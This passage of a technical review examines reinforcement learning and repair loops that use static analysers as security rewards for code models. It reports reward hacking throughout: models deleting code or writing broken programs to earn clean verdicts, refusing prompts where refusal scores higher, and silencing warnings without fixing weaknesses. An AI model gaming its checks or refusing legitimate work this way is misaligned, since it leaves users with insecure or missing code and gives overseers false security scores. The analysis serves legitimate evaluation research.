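Trained with the detector alone, the smallest model scored 0.93 on quality and 0.07 on function. It solved 12 of the 164 tasks, down from 21 before training. But all 12 solutions were clean, compared with 6 clean solutions before, so the joint rate of working, clean code doubled. The 7B model solved slightly more tasks after the same training.

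The collapse was clearer on a set of programming puzzles, where the quality reward came from MyPy, a tool that checks whether Python code uses data types consistently. The 0.5B model's clean rate reached 99.8%, but its share of working programs fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The 7B model's share of working programs fell by only about 3 percentage points.

A detector-only reward doesn't always lead to empty programs. Larger models may gain less from deleting code because they can more often write a clean program that works. The penalty for code that can't run may also have helped. It probably still applied in this comparison, because Yao and colleagues kept the rest of the training pipeline unchanged, but the early runs may not have had it.

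Training on unit tests alone caused the opposite problem on SafeSQL, a set of database tasks that Yao and colleagues also built, in which a careless solution allows SQL injection. The share of the 7B model's programs that worked rose from 65% to 87%, but the clean share fell from 88% to 6%. The tests don't penalise unsafe queries, because a query with pasted-in text and one with parameters return the same rows for ordinary input. That doesn't explain why the model moved so far towards unsafe queries, and neither does the paper. With both rewards, 86% of the programs worked and none had a finding.

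The best argument for including an analyser in the reward is probably that developers already train coding models on unit tests, and if that makes some code less safe, even an imperfect analyser could prevent part of the damage. SQL injection is a favourable case for an analyser because the difference between unsafe and safe code is plainly visible in the program.

An example from training the 0.5B model on SafeSQL shows how the two parts of the reward work together. At first, the model pasted the user's input into the query and joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. Partway through training, it switched to query parameters but still used AND. By the end, it used OR and converted the user's price limit to a number before using it. The quality reward levelled off sooner than the test reward, probably because the same repair works for nearly every SQL task, while the correct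 query differs each time.

### PurpCode: speed, missing code and refusals

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning defence in the Amazon contest. The model first learns from worked examples that cite relevant security rules before giving an answer. It then goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt. The security verdicts come from Amazon's own analyser, CodeGuru, which is set to report issues of medium or higher severity.

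Each update requires checking many answers, and an analyser takes a while to start, so starting it separately for every answer at first slowed training unacceptably. Liu and colleagues solved this by packing many answers into one request, as if they were files in a single project, and by giving each request a similar number of lines. CodeGuru could then check thousands of programs in less than a minute. In their 14B experiments, a complete update took about ten minutes on average, so the analyser no longer took up most of the time.

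The reward was initially 1 if an answer passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model then learned that "generating no code is always 'secure'". Under the revised rule, an answer to a secure-coding task gets 1 only if it contains code and CodeGuru passes that code. A refusal without code scores 0.8, and flagged code scores 0. Liu and colleagues kept some reward for refusals because a model must be able to decline malicious requests and they consider a refusal better than vulnerable code.

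If a model's code for a prompt passes the analyser with probability p, writing code earns an average reward of p. Refusing earns 0.8, so it earns a higher reward on average whenever p is below 80%. Before training, the 14B model's secure rate was about 65% on CyberSecEval and 48% on prompts from the contest's attacking teams. At those rates, refusing every prompt would earn a higher average reward than writing code.

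But p can rise during training. If six of ten answers to a prompt pass, three fail and one is a refusal, the average reward is 0.68. The refusal is 0.12 above average, so the update makes refusals slightly more likely, but each passing program is 0.32 above average and is reinforced more strongly. Once nine answers pass and one is a refusal, the average is 0.98, and the refusal is 0.18 below it. Training therefore favours refusals only temporarily on prompts for which the model can learn to write passing code, but continues to favour them on prompts for which it can't.

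PurpCode refused fewer harmless requests after training. The 14B version answered 98% of CyberSecEval's harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 90%, and 97% of the requests in XSTest, a general test for excessive refusals, up from 87%. Other parts of the training probably helped, since it also included ordinary programming tasks with unit tests, as well as security questions on which a refusal earned no reward. But these benchmarks consist of harmless requests, so they don't show how often the model refuses a legitimate task that is hard to complete without a CodeGuru finding.

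The rule also requires only that an answer contain code, not that the code do what the user asked. The paper mentions no unit tests for the secure-coding tasks, so training has to rely on its other programming tasks to keep the model's code working.

### When the finding conflicts with the task

Two examples from Liu and colleagues' comparison of CodeGuru with CodeQL show how the reward can go wrong on a legitimate task, though their paper presents both as successes for CodeGuru.

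In the first, a function has to ensure that only one copy of a process runs at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a function that opens a file, locks it and keeps it open in a global variable. CodeGuru warned that the program might never close the file, a resource leak (CWE-400). The warning is partly right, because the function also leaves the file open if another copy is already running. But when the function succeeds, the file has to stay open, because closing it would release the lock and allow a second copy to start.

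CodeGuru's standard advice for this finding is to close the file on every path, for example with Python's `with` statement. A model that followed this advice here would remove the finding but break the function. Resource leaks were among the most common weaknesses in the code from which Liu and colleagues derived their training prompts, so the model must have been trained on many tasks that involved closing files. Closing them is usually correct, but a reward based only on findings can't identify the cases where it isn't.

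In the second example, the user asks for a method that uses the hash function SHA-1 to build a key from a prefix, a namespace and some text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it, and CodeGuru flagged SHA-1 as a broken algorithm. SHA-1 is unsuitable where an attacker could exploit two inputs with the same hash, but the user doesn't say how the key will be used, so it's unclear whether that matters here. PurpCode's reward would give 0 for following the request, 0.8 for refusing it, and 1 for silently substituting an algorithm that CodeGuru accepts. Most users would probably prefer an answer that uses SHA-1 and explains the risk, but that would also score 0.

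The analyser also influenced which tasks the model practised. Liu and colleagues collected about 92,000 pieces of potentially vulnerable code and kept the 7,288 in which an analyser, usually CodeGuru, confirmed a weakness. They then used a language model to turn these into coding requests likely to produce similar flaws. This makes training efficient, because the model learns little from prompts on which the analyser never finds anything. However, weaknesses that no analyser rule covers are largely missing from both the reward and the tasks.

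### SecureCodeRL: a penalty with nothing to punish

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small DeepSeek-Coder model on programming puzzles, with a reward of 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security. The security score starts at 1 and falls if Bandit finds an issue.

Small models rarely solve these puzzles, so Sijwali and Saha gave partial credit for function. Valid syntax scores 0.2, running without an error raises the score to 0.4, and printing anything raises it to 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. Partial credit helps a model improve when nearly every attempt would otherwise score zero, but it can also reward a useless program more than a correct one. An empty program scores 0.4 for function because it runs without an error, and it gets full marks for security because it has no findings. Its total reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, while a program that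 passes every test but receives the largest security penalty gets 0.60.

In the published test, Sijwali and Saha compared four versions of the model on 20 prompts each. Bandit reported nothing for any of the 80 programs, so the penalty was never applied and the security part added the same 0.4 to every reward. A constant can't help a model distinguish better answers from worse ones, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty improves security. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge this and call their study a pilot.

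The perfect clean rate is less impressive because it counts programs that were not valid Python as clean. Only 45% of the programs from the initial version had valid syntax, and only 15% of those from one of the trained versions did. REAL would have given the invalid programs −1, but here they earn 0.4 for security.

The mean rewards in the paper are about 0.40 for all four versions, which doesn't fit the partial-credit rule. With 45% valid syntax, the mean should be at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.45. Sijwali and Saha may have calculated the means with a stricter function reward that counts only passed tests. In that case, almost all of the mean reward came from programs in which Bandit found no issues, since only one of the 80 programs passed any tests.

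The tasks made this outcome likely. The puzzles mostly require a program to read some numbers and print a result, so it has little opportunity to mishandle a password or a database. Sijwali and Saha had already tested three larger models on similar puzzles and found clean rates between 96.3% and 99.7%. StarCoder2-7B had the highest rate, though it wrote valid syntax only 20% of the time.

### SecCoderX: preventing deletion without tests

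*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that static analysers are a poor choice for rewards because they cover a limited set of weaknesses and languages, they are slow, and many need code that compiles, while a model often writes only a single function.

Speed is the easiest objection to answer. PurpCode made CodeGuru fast enough through batching, although CodeQL is harder to speed up because it has to build a database before running queries. The objection about compilation doesn't apply to Bandit or Semgrep, and it applies to CodeQL only for some languages. Limited coverage is the most serious problem, because faster computers and better batching can't help a tool find a weakness it has no rule for. During training, such a weakness earns the same reward as secure code every time it occurs.

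Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the analyser with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to detect vulnerabilities. This SecCoderX detector averaged 59% precision and 81% recall on four benchmarks. It also receives the CWE type that each prompt is meant to provoke.

Replacing the analyser does nothing about empty programs. Wu and colleagues had 24,000 synthetic prompts in five programming languages and considered it too expensive to write unit tests for them all. Instead, they compare each new program with the one the model wrote for the same prompt before training:

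reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

- Format is 1 if the answer encloses the code in the usual markers, and otherwise 0.
- Security is 2 if the detector passes the program, and otherwise 0.
- Length is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is outside these limits.
- Similarity is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the two syntax trees match, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

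The last term makes security valuable mainly when the program still resembles the original. The following examples assume that the format is correct:

| Program | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes detector, same length | 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6 |
| Flagged, same length | 0.8 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Passes detector, 40% shorter | 0.5 | 1 + 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1 |
| Flagged, 60% longer | 0.8 | 1 + 0 − 2 + 0 = −1 |
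| Empty | 0 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3 |
| Passes detector, 60% longer | 0.8 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.2 = −6.2 |

An empty program now gets a lower reward than an insecure one of normal length, so deleting the code no longer increases the reward. But when the length is outside the limits, the formula penalises a secure program more than an insecure one of the same length, because the last term becomes negative only for programs that pass the detector. If two programs are both 60% longer than the original, the insecure one gets −1 and the secure one −6.2. Greater similarity to the original lowers the secure program's reward further.

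This could affect sensible repairs of short functions. The account function from the first section has five lines, and replacing the pasted text with a parameter adds no lines. If the visitor chose the table instead, the programmer might add a one-line list of permitted tables and a two-line check, making the function 60% longer. Wu and colleagues chose the limits to leave room for added checks, which they mostly will in longer programs.

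Similar length and structure don't guarantee that a program works, and neither did similar graphs in PromSec. The original program may also contain mistakes, and the reward then encourages the model to preserve them.

Wu and colleagues tested what each term contributes by training further versions with one term removed from the reward. They measured the share of secure programs, average function, and their main measure, a combined score that counts a program's function only if it is secure. Removing the similarity term lowered average function by 5.6 points but raised the secure share by 2.0 points and the combined score by 0.5. The full reward therefore did slightly worse on the main measure than the version without the similarity term, though a half-point difference could easily be chance.

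Removing the length term didn't bring back empty programs. Average function rose by 0.8 points, while the secure share fell by 5.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length limits keep the model close to its original answer, so it tries small repairs instead of something unrelated. The term may be useful for that reason, but this experiment doesn't show it is needed to prevent deletion.

### Training and testing with the same detector

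Researchers normally test a trained model on tasks that it wasn't trained on. The evaluation is still circular if the detector that supplied the reward also scores the test, because the model may have adapted to that detector's errors.

For example, analyser A from the first section flags only 20 of a model's 40 insecure programs. Suppose training removes all the findings, so that the analyser reports a clean rate of 100%. There would still be 20 insecure programs if the model had properly repaired the flagged ones, and 40 if it had only replaced their weaknesses with others that the analyser misses.

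REAL's evaluation has this problem because the detector that supplied the training reward also decided which programs counted as clean. Yao and colleagues trained one set of models with the detector as the security reward and another with safety unit tests, which run a program and check for unsafe behaviour. Only the detector-trained models had therefore been trained on the measure used to score both sets. At 7B parameters, on the SecCodePLT tasks, the detector rated 83% of the detector-trained model's programs clean, compared with 47% of the test-trained model's. The joint rates were 62% and 32%.

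REAL also did better on functionality, a measure that doesn't depend on the detector. On the same tasks, 76% of the detector-trained model's programs worked, against 63% for the test-trained model. On SafeSQL, the two 7B models differed by one task out of 85, while the 0.5B models differed by 31 points. The detector may therefore be the more practical training signal, especially for small models, though the comparison can't show that it produces safer code.

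Both benchmarks have safety tests for every task, so Yao and colleagues could easily have made a fairer comparison by scoring both models with the tests as well as the detector. If the detector-trained model had scored higher on both, its advantage would be hard to dismiss.

Another result raises doubts about what the detector measures. They fine-tuned a model on the benchmark's own safe solutions, without any reinforcement learning. At 7B, 87% of its programs worked, but REAL's detector flagged nearly half of them. Perhaps the model learned what the solutions do but not what makes them secure. Or perhaps the detector flags code that the benchmark's creators consider safe, in which case part of REAL's advantage comes from learning a style that the detector doesn't flag. The detector's verdicts on the safe solutions would help settle this, but the paper's main text doesn't give them, and it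 reports neither precision nor recall for the detector.

Another team has since tested REAL's reward with an independent judge. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that a 3B model's score on held-out tests eventually fell while its training reward kept rising.

PurpCode's evaluation is partly circular because CodeGuru supplied the training reward and was also the detector for CyberSecEval and the judge for the attacking teams' prompts. Liu and colleagues replaced CyberSecEval's original detector with CodeGuru because they considered pattern matching inaccurate, and CodeGuru may well be more accurate. Two other benchmarks used different judges.

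| Benchmark | Judge | 14B, before → after training | 32B, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% → 76.6% | 64.8% → 80.8% |
| Attacking teams' prompts | CodeGuru | 47.9% → 79.3% | 45.8% → 77.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% → 98.4% | 29.2% → 94.8% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Test execution and CodeQL | 48% → 52% | 40% → 48% |

The largest improvement is on CodeLMSec, which was scored with CodeQL. This is good evidence that the model did more than adapt to CodeGuru's peculiarities, but CodeQL is also a static analyser and may miss some of the same weaknesses as CodeGuru. CodeLMSec also doesn't check whether the code works, and a model may be able to score well by refusing. In the same experiment, a model trained with SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but answered only 26% of CyberSecEval's harmless requests. PurpCode answers far more of those requests,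 so refusals are less likely to explain its score, but the paper doesn't report how often it refused CodeLMSec's prompts.

CWEval is the only one of the four benchmarks that requires code to be both functional and secure, and the improvement on it is small. All the published scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 Python tasks. That would mean the 14B model solved one more task and the 32B model two more. With so few tasks, even a real improvement of ten points could go unnoticed, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the gains on the other benchmarks.

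The instructions in PurpCode's tests may also have influenced the results. Every model received the same notice that static analysers would check all the code in its answer, but PurpCode had trained with nearly identical instructions. Its scores may be lower when users don't mention an analyser.

SecCoderX avoids the circularity because Wu and colleagues measured security with CyberSecEval's own checker and CWEval's tests, neither of which was used in the reward. Across three models, the combined score for security and functionality rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points on CyberSecEval, where a language model graded functionality. On CWEval, it rose by 3.9 points for one model and 1.4 for another, and fell by 0.9 for the third. A point on CWEval is roughly one task.

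## Whether a better analyser score means safer code

When a model's training reward rises while its results on held-out tests fall, as happened to the 3B model trained on REAL's reward, researchers speak of overoptimisation. Held-out tests are tests that neither the model nor the feedback signal had access to. There are general reasons to expect overoptimisation from static analysers:

1. An analyser passes some insecure programs.
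2. Training and repair favour whatever the analyser passes.
3. Some changes to a program remove the finding and leave the weakness.
4. The analyser's score can therefore rise faster than security, or rise without any gain in security.

On CWEval, Le and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged 34% of the insecure cases and 18% of the secure ones.

Static analysis did much better in an audit in *Peer Pressure* (2026), which pits attacking and defending models against each other. The audit compared an analyser's verdicts with the results of executed exploits on 600 code changes. The analyser flagged 390 of the 409 changes for which an exploit succeeded (95% recall), but also 35 of the other 191, so most of its errors were false alarms. However, its verdicts were not part of the reward, so the models had not been trained to write code that it passes. Its recall might be lower if they had been.

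The audit also shows that which errors are harmful depends on what the model is rewarded for. If attacking models were rewarded for flagged changes, they could earn rewards for the 35 false alarms, which is the paper's argument for running exploits instead. A model rewarded for clean code would benefit from the 19 misses.

A repair loop stops, or keeps the new version, when the analyser's findings disappear, and reinforcement learning makes unflagged programs more probable. Le and colleagues treat repair as the same kind of pressure as reinforcement learning, applied for a shorter time.

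The third step has the least evidence. Le and colleagues write that analysers can reward superficial rewrites that silence a warning, but neither of the two earlier works they cite is about training a model with an analyser as the reward. One is a 2010 article by Bessey and colleagues about finding bugs in real software with static analysis, and the other is the January 2026 test of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. In their critique of the field, Tessa and colleagues ask whether reported gains reflect security reasoning or only mask vulnerabilities.

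Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the score *can* improve more than security does. The size of the gap depends on which changes a model makes.

### When a real fix is the easiest change

The main objection is that properly fixing a program is often the easiest way to get a clean verdict. Bandit flags the account function because it pastes text into a query, and the standard repair, using query parameters, removes both the pasting and the danger. The small model that Yao and colleagues trained on database tasks learned to make this repair. A model's training data probably contains thousands of examples of query parameters, and far fewer insecure programs that an analyser happens to miss.

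A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. The analyser flags 60 and passes the other 40, of which 36 are secure and 4 are insecure. All 40 earn the same reward. If training eliminates the flagged programs and leaves the ratio among the others unchanged, 90 of every 100 programs will be secure. The clean rate will have risen by 60 percentage points and the secure share by 54, so the score is a good guide to security in this case.

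Now suppose the secure solution is difficult for this model. The analyser flags 90 of 100 attempts. Of the other 10, 2 are secure and 8 are insecure programs that it misses. The same training produces 20 secure programs and 80 insecure ones. The clean rate has risen by 90 points and the secure share by only 18. Real training won't preserve the ratio exactly, but a reward that is the same for both kinds of program doesn't favour the secure ones.

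Results for individual rules in the study by Lunghi and colleagues are consistent with this. Satisfying one Semgrep rule means replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, which is nearly a mechanical substitution. Another rule flags `eval`, which executes text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the surrounding code.

In 21 of 33 `eval` cases, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash turned an insecure program into a working one that the benchmark's check rated secure, and it broke no working programs. Qwen2.5-72B did this in only 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs. For Qwen2.5-72B, a clean verdict on the `eval` rule was much easier to get with a broken program than with a secure one.

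### Three outcomes behind the same score

A finding can disappear for reasons that have very different consequences for the user.

| Outcome | Analyser | Functional tests | Flagged weakness | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken code | Clean | Fail | Gone or out of reach | Gone or out of reach |
| Partial fix | Clean | Pass | Gone | May remain |
| Silenced weakness | Clean | Pass | Still there | May remain |

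Broken code includes the empty programs from early reinforcement learning runs and the functions whose risky part a technique had removed. Functional tests catch most of these.

A partial fix removes a weakness that the analyser covers but leaves others that it doesn't. The repaired account function may be an example. The repair was worth making because nobody can inject SQL into the function any more, but any visitor who types a name still receives that person's email address. If addresses are supposed to be private, the function needs a permission check, and an analyser is unlikely to report its absence.

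If a weakness is silenced without being fixed, the program still works and is still open to the attack described in the finding. This is worse than leaving the program alone, because a human reviewer no longer gets the warning. Lunghi and colleagues make the same point about vulnerabilities that guidance makes less visible.

A failed security test doesn't always show whether the code was partially fixed or still has a weakness that was only hidden from the analyser. To find out, someone has to check whether the test exploits the weakness the analyser originally flagged or a different one.

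False alarms also complicate the comparison. Analyser B from the first section flags 20 insecure programs and 20 secure ones out of 100. If a model repaired every insecure program perfectly and harmlessly rewrote the flagged secure ones so that they passed, the clean rate would rise by 40 points and the secure share by 20. So a score that rises twice as much as the secure share doesn't prove that the repairs were faulty.

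### What five rounds of repair achieved

In October 2026, Le and colleagues compared four feedback signals for repairing GPT-5.4-mini's code on CWEval. One was their own method, FALCON, which runs the program on generated attack inputs and judges the recorded behaviour. The others were CodeQL, an AI judge that reads the source code, and an AI attacker that writes security tests along with their expected results. The model had up to five repair rounds, and none of the signals had access to CWEval's own tests.

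| Feedback | Change in the share that the signal passes | Change in the joint rate on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| AI judge | +16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| AI attacker with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL's score did not improve more than the held-out test results. After five rounds, six more programs passed CodeQL, and eight more passed the functional and security tests. Of those eight, three were in Python, two in Go, two in JavaScript, one in C++ and none in C. Some may have passed because they now worked correctly rather than because they became more secure, since a program had to do both to pass. Even so, the result looks like a small number of real fixes. The gain was probably small because CodeQL misses about two thirds of the insecure cases on this benchmark, and the model gets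 no help with weaknesses that CodeQL doesn't report.

The AI judge provides the better example of a misleading score. It passed 19 more programs at the end than at the start, but the number that passed the held-out tests did not change. Six more Python programs passed those tests, but four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go, so the judge's feedback evidently helped in Python and did harm in the other two. The joint rate doesn't show whether the programs that failed were broken or still insecure.

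The older repair study by Alrashedy and colleagues hints at overoptimisation against an analyser. Their method, FDSP, has the model propose multiple solutions and makes repeated attempts with each. Compared with a version that makes one attempt per solution, the repeated attempts reduced the share of GPT-4 programs flagged by Bandit from 9.5% to 7.4% on their 470 tasks, or about ten programs. The share flagged by CodeQL, which was not used in the repair, fell from 7.9% to 7.7%, or one program. The gains from using multiple solutions instead of one transferred better, with about 12 fewer programs flagged by Bandit and 5 fewer by CodeQL.

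This pattern is consistent with the last few rounds mainly tailoring the code to Bandit, but the numbers are small. CodeQL flagged far fewer programs to begin with and may lack rules for the problems the last rounds repaired. The study also had no functional tests, and the researchers acknowledge that a repair could make a program incorrect.

Blyth and colleagues ran functional tests in their loop with Bandit and Pylint. Depending on how many issues GPT-4o had to fix at once, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 43–45% to 13–15%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 36–38% to 47–48%. The model also received error messages from failed tests, which may explain the higher pass rate, and most programs still failed. The higher pass rate is therefore only limited evidence that the model didn't reduce Bandit's warnings by breaking code.

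With two issues per round, the best setting for security, about 87% of the final programs were clean and 47% worked, so at least 40% were clean but broken. The loop keeps a version that fails its tests if the previous version also failed and had at least as many weighted findings, so a broken program can become cleaner round after round. For the working programs, the published results measure security only with Bandit, the tool that guided the repairs. Readers therefore can't tell full repairs from partial fixes, silenced weaknesses or cleared false alarms.

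### REAL's reward on held-out tests

Le and colleagues also compared security signals in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 655 tasks from the extended SecCodePLT benchmark and tested them on the other 164. Half the reward came from unit tests and half from a security signal. They varied only the security signal, and used the benchmark's functional and safety tests for the final grades.

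The signals included REAL's static analyser and SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code. The researchers also averaged the signals in pairs and trained every version three times with different random seeds.

| Security signal | Joint rate on held-out tests, 3B | Joint rate on held-out tests, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
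| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |

FALCON beat REAL by more than ten points at both model sizes. The training reward rose in all six versions, so a researcher who watched only the reward would have thought they were all going well. At 3B, SecCodePRM's held-out results eventually fell, as REAL's did.

The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so we can't judge how bad REAL's results are. Yao and colleagues report a joint rate of only 11.0% for the untrained models at both sizes, but they measured security with REAL's own detector, so that figure isn't comparable with the test results in the table.

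In their functional tests, the untrained 3B model passed 28.0% of the 164 test tasks and the untrained 7B model passed 29.9%. A model's joint rate can't be higher than the share of its programs that work. If both teams used the same tasks, tests and model versions, training with REAL's reward therefore raised the joint rate by at least 10 points at 3B and 27 at 7B. In that case, the reported 3B model was still better than the untrained one, despite the decline.

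The analyser may not have caused this improvement. When Yao and colleagues trained the same models with unit tests alone, the share of working programs rose to 77% at 3B and 78% at 7B. A large rise in working programs can increase the number that are also secure, even if a smaller proportion of working programs are secure. None of the six versions in the later comparison used unit tests alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much REAL's analyser added.

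One possible cause of the decline at 3B is that the model learned to satisfy REAL's detector with code that was still insecure. Another is that it became too defensive, avoiding everything the cautious detector might flag and so writing programs that did less than the task required. Le and colleagues feared this second effect, so they designed FALCON's reward to penalise a program only after an observed violation. The published joint rates can't distinguish insecure code that passes the detector from lost functionality.

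The model might also have memorised its training tasks, since it went through all 655 of them 50 times. Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the signals, because the FALCON versions had the same tasks and settings and held up better. But they also stayed closer to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same outputs. Some of FALCON's advantage could come from changing the model less.

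Adding REAL's analyser to FALCON raised the joint rate by 8 points at 3B, which suggests that the analyser provides useful information. Suppose a working program has a weakness that both signals detect. Its reward is 0.5, all from the unit tests. If REAL is the only security signal, a change that satisfies REAL but not FALCON raises the reward to 1, as a real fix would. If REAL and FALCON each supply half of the security score, the same change raises the reward only to 0.75, and the model has to remove the behaviour that FALCON detected to get the rest.

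Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM did not help. Both evaluate the source code without running it, so they may well miss some of the same weaknesses.

The researchers compared their own method with competitors they had retrained themselves. They worked from REAL's published code and kept the tests out of every reward, which makes the comparison fairer. But FALCON executes programs, as the benchmark's safety tests do, so it may have suited the benchmark better than a static analyser would. An independent replication that included a unit-test-only version and reported function and security separately would be much more informative than another benchmark.

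### Analyser guidance under an independent check

Lunghi and colleagues measured the gap most clearly in a November 2026 study, which scored the same programs with both the guiding analysers and each benchmark's own check. Their harness gives the model Semgrep's message either in a code comment (Comment) or in the prompt (Steering). They also tested FDSP, once with Bandit and once with Semgrep. As a control, they used Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own program without an analyser.

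The table shows changes in percentage points compared with unguided code on RiskyPy. "14B" is Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and "72B" is Qwen2.5-72B.

| Method | Works, unflagged: 14B | Works, unflagged: DeepSeek | Works, unflagged: 72B | Works, secure: 14B | Works, secure: DeepSeek | Works, secure: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 | +43.8 | +27.9 | −4.1 | +13.7 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | +48.4 | +29.7 | −4.1 | +9.1 | −4.6 |
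| Comment | +24.7 | +12.3 | +28.8 | 0.0 | −6.8 | +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 | +47.0 | +25.1 | −2.7 | +11.9 | −4.1 |
| Self-Refine | 0.0 | +16.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +11.0 | −9.1 |

Guidance raised the analysers' score in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 points, and every gain was statistically significant. On the independent measure, only two gains were significant, both with DeepSeek, and scores fell in seven of the 12 comparisons.

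The independent count on RiskyPy comes from its AI judge. On the 50 programs that two experts had labelled, the judge's labels matched one expert's 74% of the time and the other's 72%, more often than the experts' labels matched each other. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reviewer on these tasks, though both are unreliable for individual programs.

With DeepSeek, Self-Refine raised the share of working, secure programs by 11.0 points and Steering raised it by 11.9. But the share of working programs that Semgrep and Bandit did not flag rose by only 16.4 points with Self-Refine, compared with 47.0 with Steering. Judged by those analysers alone, Steering would look far better. Its real advantage is that it needed only 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, while Self-Refine needed 18.3 times as many.

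Lunghi and colleagues conclude from the gap that optimising against analysers can sometimes hide vulnerabilities, but false alarms explain a good part of the gap. DeepSeek's unguided runs produced 219 programs. Of these, 211 worked, and the analysers flagged 189 of the working ones. The published precision implies that the judge rated about 99 of those 189 as already secure. Perfect guidance would therefore have raised the share of programs that worked and were unflagged by 86 points, but the share that worked and were secure by only 41.

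Broken code explains more of the better analyser score than hidden weaknesses do. Steering reduced the number of working DeepSeek programs from 211 to 180, and the number of working but insecure programs from 96 to 39. The secure share of working programs rose from 55% to 78%, a substantial improvement. These figures are consistent with steering having hidden no weaknesses from the analyser.

The Qwen results look worse. The published rates allow an estimate of how many working, unflagged programs the judge considered insecure:

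| Model | Unguided: works, unflagged | Of these, insecure | FDSP with Semgrep: works, unflagged | Of these, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (73 programs) | 13 | 6 | 34 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (219 programs) | 42 | 20 | 107 | 41 to 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (219 programs) | 22 | 6 | 128 | 0 to 22 |

For both Qwen models, repair more than doubled the number of working programs that had no analyser findings but were insecure. Apart from any that were unflagged from the start, these programs are either partial fixes or silenced weaknesses. Many more programs had a clean report after repair, but the proportion of insecure programs among the working, unflagged ones hardly changed. It went from 46% to 41% for the smaller model and from 48% to between 38% and 51% for the larger one, so a clean report was about as uninformative as before.

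On BaxBench, steering produced mostly broken code, because Semgrep flags a network setting that the tasks require. The steering instructions gave the task priority over any conflicting recommendation, but the models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. For DeepSeek, the flagged share fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share of working, unflagged servers rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%, and the share of working, secure servers fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

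Even the attack results would have been misleading on their own. The share of DeepSeek's servers with a successful attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2% under Steering, partly because some servers no longer accepted outside connections, so the attacks couldn't reach them.

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed nearly all of the working but insecure programs, so they seldom produced findings to use as guidance. The joint rate improved by at most 4.3 points, and no improvement was statistically significant.

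### The search for silenced weaknesses

There is little direct evidence of weaknesses remaining in code after an analyser stops reporting them. None of these repair and training studies reports checking by hand whether working programs still had the same weaknesses after the findings disappeared.

The closest measurement is the "Silenced" label used by Lunghi and colleagues. They examined 780 cases in which a Semgrep rule had interrupted Steering and compared each final program with the unguided one.

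| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Finding still present, or program already secure without guidance | 484 |
| Guidance broke a working program | 107 |
| Finding gone, program works and is secure | 80 |
| Finding gone, program works but is insecure ("Silenced") | 57 |
| Program already broken without guidance | 52 |

The 57 cases labelled "Silenced" are an upper limit on the number of hidden vulnerabilities. The benchmark checks the whole program, so a program also gets this label if one weakness was repaired but it has another, unrelated one. The researchers warn that the label doesn't necessarily mean the vulnerability was hidden.

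The breakdown by rule suggests that many of these cases were partial fixes. Of the 57, 34 fell under the XML parser rule. Swapping the parser is the standard repair, so if the program was still insecure afterwards, the cause was probably elsewhere in the code. A silenced weakness seems more plausible in the 23 cases under other rules, which make up 3% of all 780. One person could read all 23 in a day or two, and that would tell us more about this question than any of the rates above.

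Alrashedy and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4's repair attempts, 23 successful and 7 unsuccessful. In every case, FDSP's proposed solutions included at least one usable way to address the problem. In the unsuccessful cases, three involving SQL injection and four involving risky library calls, the model did not follow that advice. This supports the objection that models can usually identify the real fix. But the inspection focused on the proposals, and the researchers don't report a separate check for weaknesses that remained after Bandit stopped flagging them.

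Dai and colleagues read the 183 DeepSeek-Coder programs that no longer worked and that the analyser no longer flagged. About 8 were still vulnerable, but because all 183 were broken, this count doesn't measure how often a weakness survives in working code.

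## Execution tests, trained detectors and human review as alternatives

Running an attack against a repaired program can show whether the attack still works, which an analyser's report can't. For example, a test of a function that opens files for website visitors can request a file outside the permitted folder and check whether the function returns it. The same test works however the programmer wrote the function. But somebody has to write the attack, and the program has to run.

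### Benchmarks that run the code

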